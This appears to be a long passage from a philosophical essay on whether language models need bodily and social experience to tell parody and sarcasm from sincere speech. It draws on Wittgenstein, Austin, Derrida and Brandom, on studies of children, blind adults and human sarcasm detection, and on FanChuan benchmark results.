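In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether people are too hasty in assuming that a baby's smile is not pretence. He added that lying is a language-game that people have to learn like any other. A language-game is an activity in which words play a part, such as giving orders or telling jokes. He then asked why a dog cannot simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. Someone might teach a dog to howl on certain occasions when it is not in pain, he wrote, but "the right surroundings" for real simulation would still be missing.

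Wittgenstein says that a dog taught to howl when it is not in pain is not really simulating pain, because the necessary surroundings are missing. He does not say there what these are, but they presumably include people who take a howl as a sign of pain, and some reason for wanting to mislead them. Without them, the dog could howl perfectly and still not be pretending. By the same reasoning, a machine could write an excellent spoof award citation without mocking anybody. But the remark is about producing a pretence, and recognising one is a different task. A football fan who has never played can learn from television replays to tell a dive from a real foul.

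Jacquette reports John Searle's objection that lying is not a separate game, because people learn to lie in learning to tell the truth. Anyone who knows the rule that assertions should be true already knows what breaking it would involve. Searle thought fiction was different because a further convention suspends the rule, and readers have to learn that convention. A novelist who writes "it was raining" therefore breaks no rule. Parody is like fiction in this way. The deputy who lies to the chief executive about the manager's leadership breaks the rule, whereas whoever invented the newsletter's chairman relies on readers to see that the rule is suspended. If Searle is right, a system that had learned what earnest praise involves would need little more to understand lying, but it would still have to learn the conventions of spoofs. Neither philosopher's argument shows that it could learn them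 only by taking part.

### Austin, Derrida and Searle on detached words

Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), examined utterances that perform an act, such as naming a ship, and the ways they can go wrong. If a passer-by smashes the bottle against the bow and declares the ship the *Mr. Stalin*, the ship does not get that name, because nobody chose the passer-by to name it. Austin deliberately left out words spoken by an actor on stage, in a poem or in a soliloquy, where he said people use language "in ways parasitic upon its normal use". Friggieri (2014), in *Etiolations*, notes that Austin mentioned jokes alongside plays and poems in a related essay.

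In the thesis *Deconstruction and Speech Act Theory*, Halion (1989) takes "parasitic" to mean that nobody could understand these uses without first grasping the conventions of ordinary speech. The spoof citation fits this description. It commends nobody, and a reader who did not know what award citations are for would just find it odd.

But a practice can depend on an earnest original even if a reader has never met it. There would be no spoofs of melodrama without melodrama, yet many people know the villain who ties a heroine to the railway line only from spoofs, and worked out the earnest version from those. Austin's point therefore supports step 1, that telling the uses apart takes a grasp of the normal use, but it doesn't settle how a reader has to acquire it.

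In *Signature Event Context* (1971), Jacques Derrida objected that Austin had treated quoting words and acting them on stage as exceptions, when all language can be used in these ways. He starts with writing, which must remain readable after its author and intended reader are dead, and so works like "a kind of machine" that keeps running without its maker. Anyone can quote a sentence from a text in a new setting. Even "green is or" has a use, as an example of an ungrammatical string. Derrida argued that the same is true of speech. A couple's "I do" marries them because it repeats a formula that others recognise, and if couples can repeat it at weddings, actors can repeat it on stage. On this view, serious speech could not work unless people could also quote it or act it.

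This partly helps the case for a system that learns from detached text. People also do much of their reading without the author present, so detachment alone cannot disqualify a machine. But Derrida also held that no context finally settles how to take a sentence, because someone can always move it to another context, and this problem affects people as much as machines. If someone crops the newsletter's name out of a screenshot of the spoof citation, the next reader may take the citation for a real award.

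Searle replied to Derrida in 1977 that Austin had left out stage speech as a matter of method. He argued that it makes sense to explain real promises first, because there could be no stage promises without them. He also accused Derrida of confusing three things: repeating words, quoting them and pretending with them. All words are repeatable, but an actor who says "I promise" is pretending with the words, not quoting them. And someone who finds a dead stranger's letter still understands it by treating it as something a person meant. On Searle's view, then, a reader who knows all the repeatable forms of a language must still work out what a person would be doing with the words at hand. Hearers must do the same to recognize irony, according to the theories of irony.

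Halion argues that Searle's work, unlike Austin's, does allow a firm line between normal and parasitic uses. Nakassis makes a more useful point here in *Citation and Citationality*, arguing that a citation repeats earlier words while marking itself as not quite the same thing, and that Derrida's emphasis on what is always possible obscures how people have to achieve this in a particular context. Any sentence could be a quotation or a spoof, but a reader needs to know whether a particular sentence is one. The marks that settle this, such as an invented chairman, often survive when text is copied, but gestures such as a raised eyebrow are lost.

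### Which commitments a parodist withholds

The philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion explains what the parodist holds back. Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication* that, on this theory, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Other people may then ask the speaker for reasons and hold the speaker to the consequences. A speaker who can give good reasons is entitled to the claim. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. Participants keep score of what the others are committed and entitled to, and understanding a remark means knowing how it changes the score.

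When the sincere admirer of ruthlessness says "That is what I call leadership" of the manager who blamed an intern, the listener takes the admirer to be committed to the view that blaming the intern was good leadership. The admirer now owes a reason for that view, and should say the same of any other manager who does it. The lying deputy makes the same commitment without believing it, which is why the chief executive can come back a year later and say, "You told me this was a leader." The ironic colleague does not make that commitment, so a listener who protests, "So you think we should blame interns?" has misunderstood the colleague's commitment. The colleague is committed to the view that the manager behaved badly, and someone could challenge that by showing that the intern really did lose the files.

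Brandom's account distinguishes the ironist from the liar by the commitments each publicly takes on. A test for sincere belief would group them together, because neither believes what they say. The account also makes clear that a machine would have to decide which commitments a remark adds to those the speaker already has.

Fenoglio denies that language models keep score at all. When someone talks to a model, the person decides whether its answer is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and an answer nobody reads has no standing. Fenoglio argues that this would hold however capable the models became. If so, a model that writes "That is what I call leadership" uses the concept neither genuinely nor parodically, because it has no commitments to undertake or withhold.

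Some researchers describe a model's side of a conversation as role-play, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe it as pretend play. Taken literally, that description also runs into the problem of Wittgenstein's dog, because something that has never asserted anything in earnest lacks the surroundings for pretending to assert. But all of this concerns the model's own remarks, and a model without commitments could still be right about which ones a person has undertaken.

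### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following even ordinary stories often takes a reader who cares what kind of person to be. People understand a story about humiliation partly because they too could be humiliated. The bodily argument also appealed to stakes such as hunger and fear, but the stakes in this argument are mostly a person's standing with other people. The anthropologist who learns what a village finds shameful is again a partial answer to the argument.

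Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a similar argument from enactive cognitive science, which treats thinking as something living beings do to keep themselves going. A living body is always breaking down and has to act to hold itself together. Enactive researchers call this precariousness and find a version of it in conversation. Two people trying to coordinate can always misunderstand each other, and each remark that fixes one misunderstanding may cause another. Birhane and McGann cite a finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification every 84 seconds on average. They conclude that language is an activity, and compare a collection of text to water taken from a river. In their view, language models have no body, do not participate and have "nothing at stake".

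Their main example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use to get past automatic moderation. Social media platforms may remove or hide posts containing words connected with subjects such as death and sex, so people who want to discuss these subjects write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+". For such a word to catch on, somebody must mind being silenced enough to look for a way round the filter. Readers must then guess the meaning from what they know about the writer and the platform, and start using the word themselves. Birhane and McGann argue that a language model can adopt a new word introduced in a prompt but cannot effectively invent one, because it lacks the urgency and shared experience that produce such words.

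Suppose someone posts on a forum, "I've been an accountant for six years." The writer may keep books for a living, or may be a sex worker using algospeak to avoid the filter. A bookkeeper who knows the code may also be making a joke. The sentence is the same in each case, so the reader has to know about the filter, the code and the kind of people who post there. But a parent could learn all this by reading the forum for two weeks without posting. Algospeak is therefore good evidence that codes come from a shared need, but much weaker evidence that only people who share the need can read them.

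Outsiders tend to learn a group's code late. A model whose training ended before a code caught on will miss it unless the thread or a web search provides a clue. It is therefore reasonable to expect from the social argument that models, like most people over forty, will make more mistakes with new in-jokes than with old ones.

The claim about invention is less secure. If a program lowers a model's score during training whenever the model uses a listed word, the training favours finding a substitute. Even if this pressure isn't urgency, it could produce new words. Birhane and McGann also say that models are poor at humour and sarcasm, citing a 2023 study in which 25 jokes, repeated, made up over 90 per cent of the 1,008 that ChatGPT produced. That result is old, and the study examined ChatGPT's ability to tell jokes rather than understand them.

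### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes co-text from context, which brings this dispute closer to something researchers can measure. Co-text is the text surrounding a word or sentence. Context includes the co-text, the situation, the speaker's purpose, what people know about one another, and their culture. Durt's example is the sentence "This is a very insightful paper", which can be praise or sarcasm. If a referee writes it in a report and then lists basic errors, the co-text is enough to show the sarcasm. If a rival says only this sentence in a corridor, there is no co-text, and the listener has to rely on what they know about the rival.

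Durt argues that language models have only co-text, and that a camera or a motor would just give them more of it. This claim, like a similar one by Floridi and colleagues, needs a reason for treating a camera's signals differently from the optic nerve's. Durt's reason is that the world means something to babies before they have any words. Durt concludes that models do not understand language, but thinks the useful question is how far processing co-text can make up for missing context. Durt's answer is that it can do so remarkably well, because the patterns in text come from people using words in real situations.

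*Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, an earlier paper by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, argues that the patterns language models capture are those common in public language use, including its clichés and biases, although the record of that use is incomplete and distorted. This should help models recognise parody, since parodists exaggerate clichés. A system trained on thousands of award citations is well placed to notice that "valour under questioning" overdoes it. It would have more trouble with a remark that depends on something nobody wrote down because everyone in the office knew it.

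The boundary between co-text and the rest of context can also move. When a minute-taker writes "(laughter)" after a remark, part of the situation becomes text. A tester does something similar by giving a model the earlier messages in a thread. A text-only system therefore lacks more context in some cases than in others.

### Whether being corrected is taking part

Much of social life is recorded. When people reply to the spoof citation online with "brilliant" or a demand for an apology to the manager, they are, in Brandom's terms, keeping score in public, and a model can learn from their replies. But they may misjudge a parody, as the people who wrote earnest letters to the parody site Landover Baptist did.

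Birhane and McGann object that a model's training text is fixed. A person changes a practice while learning it, whereas a model does not add to its training text as it learns. This is largely true, but it is hard to see why telling a spoof citation from a real one should depend on having helped to change how people write citations.

Feedback training is a better candidate for taking part in social life. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who shows a pupil how to continue an ornamental pattern. The teacher draws some of it, the pupil copies, and the teacher responds with agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement. The pupil learns to go on to new cases, even if the teacher never defines anything. People's ratings of a model's answers can work similarly, because they also affect how the model answers questions that no rater has seen. A rater who marks down an answer that reported the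 spoof citation as news is correcting the mistake of treating a parodic use as genuine.

A critic could say that this is more like teaching the dog to howl. But Wittgenstein also used *abrichten*, a German word for training animals, to describe how children first learn to speak, so he did not think such training was incompatible with learning a language.

The pupil and the model still differ. A pupil who is unsure what the teacher intends can ask, and Wittgenstein says the teacher would answer. The pupil may eventually correct other people, including the teacher. A model in feedback training usually gets only a score, often from another program that imitates human raters. Wittgenstein also thought that communication requires people to agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. He linked this agreement to a shared form of life, roughly the ways of living and responding that people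 have in common. Feedback training can produce agreement in judgements, for example about which citations are spoofs, without producing a shared life.

Feedback training counts as social correction if learners need only other people's verdicts to acquire the skill, since it supplies those verdicts. If learners must also be able to question or dispute a correction, most feedback training does not qualify.

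Conversation with users comes closer to participation in social life, because a user can write "that was a joke" and the model can revise its answer or ask what the user meant. But *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry*, a 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public, argues that models are not open to correction by other people as humans are. It draws on the sociologist Lawrence Wieder, who in 1971 imagined a society of puppets whose words had no connection to a world outside their talk. The puppets could not lie, because whatever they said would be true. By the same logic, they could not parody an earnest claim, because no claim could be wrong. Wieder thought that computers treated language this way, and the post extends the comparison to language models.

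Users correct models all the time, so the claim that models are not open to correction is too strong. Models differ from people more in the social consequences of being corrected and in how long the correction lasts. If a colleague congratulated the manager on the spoof award, coworkers would bring it up for years. A model that made the same mistake might do better for the rest of the conversation, but it could repeat the mistake with the next user unless it had a memory or its developer trained it on the exchange.

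It may also be possible to detect a withheld commitment without having commitments. A child who is too young to marry can tell a stage wedding from a real one, which shows that a judge need not be able to undertake the particular commitment in question. Defenders of the social argument can reply that the child makes and breaks promises every week, and so knows from experience what a commitment is. Every human judge has some commitments, so no human case could show that a judge with none would succeed. If Fenoglio is right about language models, they have no commitments, and their performance on hard cases is better evidence than any comparison with children.

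### What would count as participation

The arguments suggest several criteria for participation, and a machine could meet some of them more easily than others.

| Criterion | Source | Could a machine pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with people's judgements in new cases | Wittgenstein | Yes, and tests can measure it |
| Asking for clarification and repairing misunderstandings | Birhane and McGann | Yes, and current chatbots do some of both |
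| Coining words under pressure that a community adopts | Birhane and McGann | Yes, and researchers could observe it |
| Having to act to keep oneself from falling apart | Birhane and McGann | Perhaps, but a chatbot does not have to |
| Occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction one | Brandom, as Fenoglio applies him | Perhaps, but its behaviour could not show it |

Birhane and McGann accept that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, but they say fluent text could not be evidence of success. Yet they argue that if models felt any pressure to communicate, they would probably already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. If the lack of such steering is evidence against participation, a model that did steer conversations this way should provide at least some evidence for it.

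Fenoglio is more consistent and says openly that no behaviour can satisfy the criterion, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge one's claims and impose consequences. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. Limited companies already occupy a similar one without a body or feelings, since courts hold them to their contracts and can wind them up. Lawmakers could require an AI system to have a deposit that it forfeits whenever it misleads someone. That might partly meet Fenoglio's criterion, but it would not make the system better at recognising parody.

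People can also lose their place in a group and still be able to tell genuine uses of its concepts from parodic ones. Austin observed that someone who rejects a code of honour is liable to sanctions, and that others may refuse to play with them. Such a person still gets the group's jokes. A defender of the view that concepts need social participation can answer that the outcast learned to get the jokes while still a member. But this is a claim about how people acquire the skill, so evidence about people with unusual social experience could count against it.

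## What human differences in experience show

Psychologists have studied many of the ways people differ in bodily and social experience. A two-year-old has spent far less time among people than an adult, someone born blind has never seen red, and a person reading an email cannot hear the sender's voice. If people need one kind of experience to learn how a speaker is using a word, those who lack it should make mistakes that others don't.

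### Jokes and pretence at two, irony years later

Children meet jokes and pretence in actions long before they can follow irony. Someone who pulls a hat down over their eyes may be joking, or may have put it on badly. In a study by Elena Hoicka and Merideth Gattis, a researcher showed toddlers wrong actions and either laughed or said "oops!" According to *Little comedians* (2008), a blog post about the study, children aged 25 months and over corrected the action more often after "oops!" and copied it more often after laughter, but younger toddlers did not.

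Pretence is harder to test because a child who copies a pretend action may only be copying the movements. Rakoczy and Tomasello (2006), in *Two-year-olds grasp the intentional structure of pretense acts*, addressed this problem in a study of 18 children of about 27 months and 30 of about 22 months. An experimenter tipped a closed container of water over a cup for about 15 seconds. When pretending to pour, the experimenter looked playful and made the sound of running water. When trying to pour, the experimenter looked puzzled and said "Hm?" No water came out in either case. The child then got the container, with a teddy, a toy fork and a wrench within reach.

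Rakoczy and Tomasello focused on responses that went beyond what the child had just seen. Giving the teddy a drink showed that the child had taken the pouring as pretence, while opening the container with the wrench showed that the child had taken it as a failed attempt. The 27-month-olds clearly distinguished pretending from trying, and the 22-month-olds did so less firmly. Over two pretending trials, the younger children averaged about 0.8 pretend responses and 0.5 real attempts. Over two trying trials, they averaged about 0.3 and 1.0 respectively.

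Before the test, the experimenter had played pretend games with the teddy and solved problems with the wrench, so the children may simply have learned to pair playful noises with the teddy and puzzled noises with the wrench. Remarks such as "we have to open it first", which also counted, are harder to explain that way. In either case, the children relied on the experimenter's face and voice, because the movements matched.

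Parents give the same sort of help at home. If they joke that ducks say moo, they often correct themselves, and if they pretend to eat, they repeat the movement and add sound effects. Hoicka and Butcher (2016), in *Parents Produce Explicit Cues which Help Toddlers Distinguish Joking and Pretending*, found that toddlers use such cues to guide their own behaviour. Nakamichi (2015) reported that 18-month-olds whose mothers gave more cues while pretending understood another person's pretence better six months later. This correlation may not be causal, since mothers who give more cues may also talk to their children more.

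Two-year-olds still understand much less than parody requires. In earlier experiments by Angeline Lillard, children heard about a character, Moe, who hops like a rabbit but does not know what rabbits are. Most four-year-olds said Moe was pretending to be a rabbit. They did not yet understand that a pretender has to know about the thing imitated, just as the writer of a spoof award citation must know what award citations are like.

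Children understand irony later still, though researchers disagree about when. *Mom said it in quotation marks*, a study of eight-year-olds, cites estimates ranging from three or four years old to about ten. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers test different abilities. A child can notice that a speaker doesn't mean the words without being able to explain why. In 2008 Eva Filippova and Janet Astington tested 72 children aged five, seven and nine, along with 24 adults, and asked separately about the speaker's meaning, beliefs and intentions. Understanding improved with age, but the nine-year-olds still lagged behind the adults. Children who were better at theory-of-mind tasks were also better at irony, even after the researchers allowed for age, memory and language ability.

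Language matters too. Zajączkowska and Abbot-Smith (2020) cite many studies in which children with better language skills, or at least larger vocabularies, did better at interpreting irony. They also argue that children probably need experience of language to learn what tone of voice contributes. Part of what a child needs may therefore be available in text, although text includes laughter, sound effects and puzzled faces only when somebody describes them.

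The developmental evidence supports the social argument to the extent that people learn this skill with much help from others. But all the children in these studies had that help, so the results can't show whether written cues, such as a reply explaining that a post was a joke, could replace it.

### Colour without sight

The strong claim about simulation, that a concept simply is a re-enactment of perception, implies that people born blind lack colour concepts. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke similarly thought that a blind person might memorise that marigolds are yellow but would not understand colour.

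In 2019 the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues Judy Kim and Giulia Elli tested what people born blind know about the appearance of animals. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

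Colour was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. They judged, for example, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

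In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations, saying that a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and a car's colour is a matter of taste. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them beforehand.

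The results from Bedny's team suggest which jokes a missing sense would affect, although the team did not test jokes. Suppose a spoof council newsletter announces that the town's stop signs will now be a tasteful grey to blend in with the buildings. Somebody who has never seen red can find that ridiculous, because the joke depends on knowing that a stop sign's colour is meant to make it stand out. The same person would find it harder to fully appreciate a joke that depends on the exact shade of a politician's fake tan.

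Blind people's ability to reason about colour is strong evidence that someone can have a concept without the matching sensation, unless having the concept of red just means knowing what red looks like. Blind people lack the concept by that definition, but spotting a parodic use mostly takes reasoning, which they can still do. However, blind adults disagreed with sighted people about the colours of animals, despite spending their lives among people who could have told them. This gives some reason to doubt that a learner can pick up any fact that people find easy to put into words. A language model may not have the same gap, because it reads far more text than anyone hears in a lifetime.

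### Sarcasm that does not arrive

Adults with ordinary senses and social lives are often not good at recognising irony, particularly in writing, though the bodily and social arguments would both lead us to expect them to be.

Kruger and colleagues compared email with speech in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). Students sent each other sarcastic and serious statements, and the recipients judged which were which. The senders expected recipients to get nearly four in five right in either medium. Recipients who heard the statements got roughly three-quarters right, but those who read them by email got only a little over half right, hardly better than chance. Kruger and colleagues suggest that writers "hear" their intended tone as they write and forget that the reader cannot.

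A shared history may not protect people from this overconfidence. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues found in *The closeness-communication bias* (2010) that people who used an ambiguous phrase to convey a particular meaning overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence of having been understood, though the finding does not mean that friends understand each other less well than strangers do.

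Senders in the email experiment were told what to convey, but Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, used remarks that people had made for their own reasons. They asked Twitter users to submit four of their own past tweets, one sarcastic and three not, and to explain why the sarcastic one was sarcastic. The tweets had to make sense without pictures. Three other people then labelled each of the 459 tweets in a test set, and the majority label counted. To limit cultural misunderstandings, Oprea and Magdy chose labellers who matched one another in country and gender.

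| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Writer did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30 per cent. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 were not, or 45 per cent. They agreed with the writers on 83 per cent of all the tweets, but calling every tweet sincere would have produced 81 per cent agreement. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are sarcastic with the share of sarcastic tweets that are flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who flags nothing scores 0, and these readers scored 0.616.

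One of the sarcastic tweets thanks an author for being entertaining at a book signing and adds, "You did not disappoint!" The person who tweeted this explained that the author had accused them, in front of the queue, of lying about having a flight to catch. Anyone in that queue would have understood the tweet, but other readers could only guess, however rich their own social lives were.

Giving readers the situation helps, but some differences remain. In *Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends*, Jang, Braun and Frassinelli (2023) asked 60 people to write replies to an imaginary best friend, Steve, in 32 situations, such as Steve cancelling a night out for the fourth time. The writers rated how sarcastic each reply was and ticked their reasons for writing it. Then 360 observers, six for each writer, read the situations and replies, rated how sarcastic each reply was, and ticked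 the reasons they thought the writer had.

Both writers and observers rated replies as more sarcastic when Steve was being silly or annoying and when the reply was meant as friendly or hilarious mockery, and as less sarcastic when it was meant to be direct or kind. Observers also tended to give higher sarcasm ratings when they thought the writer was gently criticising Steve, but the writers' own ratings showed no such overall link. A written account of the situation was therefore enough for strangers to judge sarcasm roughly as the writers did, but not to agree with them on borderline cases.

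### Seeing the joke and missing its target

People can misread parody even when they hear the speaker's tone of voice. On the American television programme *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit and almost never broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed a clip to 332 students and asked what they thought Colbert believed. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to say that he was using satire and not serious.

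LaMarre explained on WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire* that conservatives understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed that his real target was liberal thinking. She was correcting reporters who had taken the result to mean that conservatives had missed the joke. In Brandom's terms, conservatives saw that Colbert was playing a part but attributed the wrong commitments to him, so they would have passed a test that consisted only of the question "Is this satire?"

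Colbert's performance made this possible. In an interview about global warming, he suggested that if the ice melted, "maybe now Greenland will actually turn green". The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had made a similar argument in earnest, the situation Poe's law describes. LaMarre and colleagues contrast Colbert with Jon Stewart, another television satirist, who regularly reminded viewers where he stood by laughing at himself and moving in and out of character. As early as 1974, Vidmar and Rokeach found that viewers who shared the politics of Archie Bunker, the bigot in the comedy *All in the Family*, thought he was making legitimate points.

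Haugeland argued that readers need to care about what is at stake to follow a story. Colbert's conservative viewers presumably cared about politics, and LaMarre and colleagues think that wanting to see their own side in a good light skewed how they interpreted him. The data fit that explanation but do not prove it, because conservatives may also have heard more pundits say the same kinds of things sincerely. If the explanation is right, belonging to a social group can make a person worse at recognising a parody of that group.

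Familiarity can mislead people as well. Lin (2022), in *Medium of mass misinformation*, recalls an American politician who attacked the health organisation Planned Parenthood over an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex" that a satirical article had invented. Lin tested whether people believe satire more when they see it twice. In the first experiment, 110 people rated how interesting 80 headlines were, half real and half satirical. Two days later they rated the truth of 80 headlines, 40 of which they had seen in the first session, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

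Repeated headlines averaged 3.22 and new ones 3.04, with about the same increase for satirical headlines as for real ones. Repetition therefore moved people slightly towards belief without convincing them. Satirical headlines averaged 2.89, on the "false" side of the scale. Real ones were also on that side, at 3.37, partly because Lin had chosen real and satirical headlines of fairly similar plausibility. In a second experiment with 206 people, Lin warned half of them that some headlines were satirical. The warning did not reliably change how true people found the headlines or the effect of repetition.

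The 51 undergraduates in that experiment rated the truth of real headlines at 3.35 and of satirical ones at 3.24, and Lin found no statistically significant difference between the two. The students weren't asked whether a headline was a joke, and they saw no pictures or publication names. Even so, having bodies and social lives didn't help them much when they had only a single line of text to judge.

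### No human comparison for a system without senses

Adults sometimes miss the sarcasm in an email, which shows that a body and a social life are not enough for reliable judgement. Such failures do not refute step 2 of the argument, which is that both are necessary.

The studies of blind people are evidence about whether sight is necessary, but not about whether the other senses are. Their participants could hear, touch, taste and feel pain. They had also learned language in conversation with people who could correct their mistakes and answer questions, such as what makes a sunset worth watching. Even combined, studies of people who each lack one sense cannot show what would happen to a learner that lacked all of them, because each person's remaining senses may make up for the missing one.

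There is also no group of people who know a language but have had no social life. Children who have grown up with almost no human contact have also missed out on language, so their difficulties can't show which loss matters for recognising irony. The right comparison would be someone like Mandelkern and Linzen's imaginary Izzy, who knows the world only through a text screen.

Language models lack some human experience, but they also train on more jokes, and more arguments about jokes, than anyone could read. This might make up for never having heard a laugh. Evidence from humans can't show whether it does, because nobody has learned from that much text and nothing else.

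## Tests on parody and satire collected from real sources

To measure how well language models recognise parody that people wrote for one another, researchers collect comments or news sentences, ask people to label them, and count how often a model gives the same label. Most scores so far are low. Low scores are to be expected if AI needs a body and a social life to recognise parody, but there are other reasons to expect them. Parody is rare in some collections, people disagree about the labels, and models are often given less of the conversation than the labellers saw.

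### Fake supporters in online arguments

*Fanchuan* is a Chinese internet term for posing as someone on the opposite side of an argument, often to make that side look ridiculous. For *FanChuan*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,210 comments by 14,755 users on seven subjects, four in Chinese and three in English. The largest set is about a vocational school student who came 12th in the first round of Alibaba's mathematics competition. Some people who suspected her of cheating posed as admirers. One praised her strength and Alibaba's vision, and asked the company to make an exception and admit her to its research academy. The other sets cover bride prices, a video maker's elaborate system for getting people to drink more water, an esports final, campus life and, in two cases, Donald Trump and his supporters.

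The coauthors labelled the comments themselves. Native speakers of each language read about the controversy, looked at each comment in context, and decided which side it took and whether it was parody. Three annotators voted on each label, and if they could not agree, the one who knew most about the topic decided. An experienced annotator then rechecked every comment labelled as parody and any that only a language model had flagged.

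Nobody asked the commenters what they meant, so the labels record what well-informed readers took the comments to mean. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, call this perceived sarcasm, as opposed to intended sarcasm, where the writer supplies the label. Oprea and Magdy's tweets were labelled for intended sarcasm.

A comment in the bride-price set tells a woman whose boyfriend won't hand over his salary card that he isn't worth keeping, that there are many good men, and that she is wasting her priceless youth. The annotators labelled it parody because the writer says "sis", as a woman might, and takes an extreme position. Four language models all classified it as sincere. Claude 3.5's stated reason was that the wording and opinions matched what some people really think. Poe's law applies here, and only the writer could confirm which label is right.

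The main test covered those four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and a smaller version of GPT-4o. They date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Each prompt contained a single comment and an instruction to answer 1 for parody and 0 otherwise. The models' F1 scores ranged from 7.8 to 41.2 per cent.

The instruction did not explain what counted as parody, and the annotators used the word broadly. When a student complained that a roommate had brought a girlfriend to stay overnight, the annotators counted the reply "Jealous?" as parody, though many people would call it a taunt.

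### Scores when parody is rare

An F1 score of 16 per cent sounds terrible, but what it means depends on how rare parody is. Suppose a lazy moderator flags every comment in a set of N comments, of which k are parody. The moderator finds all the parodies, but only k/N of the flags are correct. F1 is twice the product of those two shares divided by their sum, which comes to

F1 = 2k / (N + k)

In the Alibaba set, 489 of the 8,353 comments are parody, so the lazy moderator scores 978/8,842, or about 11 per cent. Flagging comments at random would score lower. The table compares the lazy moderator with the five language models and with the best of the smaller classifiers that Zheng and colleagues trained on labelled comments.

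| Dataset | Parody comments | F1 from flagging everything (%) | F1 of language models (%) | F1 of best trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-Math (Chinese) | 489 of 8,353 | 11.1 | 13.2–16.2 | 16.0 |
| BridePrice (Chinese) | 84 of 1,774 | 9.0 | 11.1–13.5 | 22.2 |
| DrinkWater (Chinese) | 113 of 3,659 | 6.0 | 7.8–9.2 | 17.4 |
| CS2 esports (Chinese) | 196 of 3,196 | 11.6 | 16.0–20.5 | 21.4 |
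| CampusLife (English) | 89 of 1,206 | 13.7 | 28.9–41.2 | 28.2 |
| Tiktok-Trump (English) | 97 of 1,634 | 11.2 | 27.7–39.5 | 24.9 |
| Reddit-Trump (English) | 171 of 1,388 | 21.9 | 33.3–37.3 | 24.2 |

On the Alibaba comments, the language models did only a little better than flagging every comment as parody would. They did clearly better on the Reddit comments about Trump, scoring 33 to 37 per cent against 22. The figures for flagging everything use each full set, while Zheng and colleagues tested on 30 per cent of the comments, where the share of parody may differ slightly.

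Even a good judge would get a modest score on these sets. Someone who caught 80 per cent of the parodies and wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the sincere comments would score 84 per cent if half the comments were parody. On the Alibaba comments, where parody is much rarer, the same person would flag 391 comments correctly and 786 wrongly, and would score 47 per cent. The people who judged Oprea and Magdy's tweets scored 62 per cent, but sarcasm was more common there, and flagging every tweet would have scored 32 per cent. *FanChuan* gives no score for human readers, so it is hard to say how far the models fell short of what was possible.

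Some of the test sets are also very small. Thirty per cent of the bride-price comments would contain about 25 parodies, so one or two lucky guesses could noticeably change a score. And the trained classifiers seem to have benefited from information about how rare parody was, which the language models did not have. The cut-offs that *FanChuan* lists for the classifiers match the share of sincere comments in each set, for example 0.9415 for Alibaba.

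### With and without the conversation

The annotators saw the context, but the language models in the table did not. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with background on the topic and, where available, the comment that the writer was replying to. GPT-4o's average F1 score over the seven sets rose from 24.0 to 28.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 22.4 to 24.8. Claude 3.5 and the smaller GPT-4o gained less than a point each, while Qwen 2.5 fell from 20.6 to 18.0. Context also lowered scores on the TikTok comments about Trump.

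Missing context explains part of the low scores, but adding it helped these models much less than one might expect, perhaps partly because the background was too general. For example, a reader told that a video maker built a system to encourage people to drink water would not learn that viewers already thought he was a poor engineer.

*FanChuan* also includes some of the models' explanations. One commenter repeatedly called the water system a great "idea", using a Chinese word that sounds like "dog shit". All four models correctly labelled this as parody, but they cited the repetition and exaggerated praise, and none mentioned the pun. In another case, a fan angrily called an esports player trash, and three of the four models took this sincere insult for parody because it was so extreme. This is the kind of mistake step 4 predicts, since the models seem to have treated exaggeration as a sign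 of parody whether or not the writer was sincere.

But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 explained the Alibaba comment well. GPT-4o pointed out that the academy's entry requirements are extremely high, so asking it to admit the student was unrealistic. That explanation requires knowledge of the academy as well as the ability to spot exaggerated wording. These are a few chosen examples, so they can't show how common either kind of answer was.

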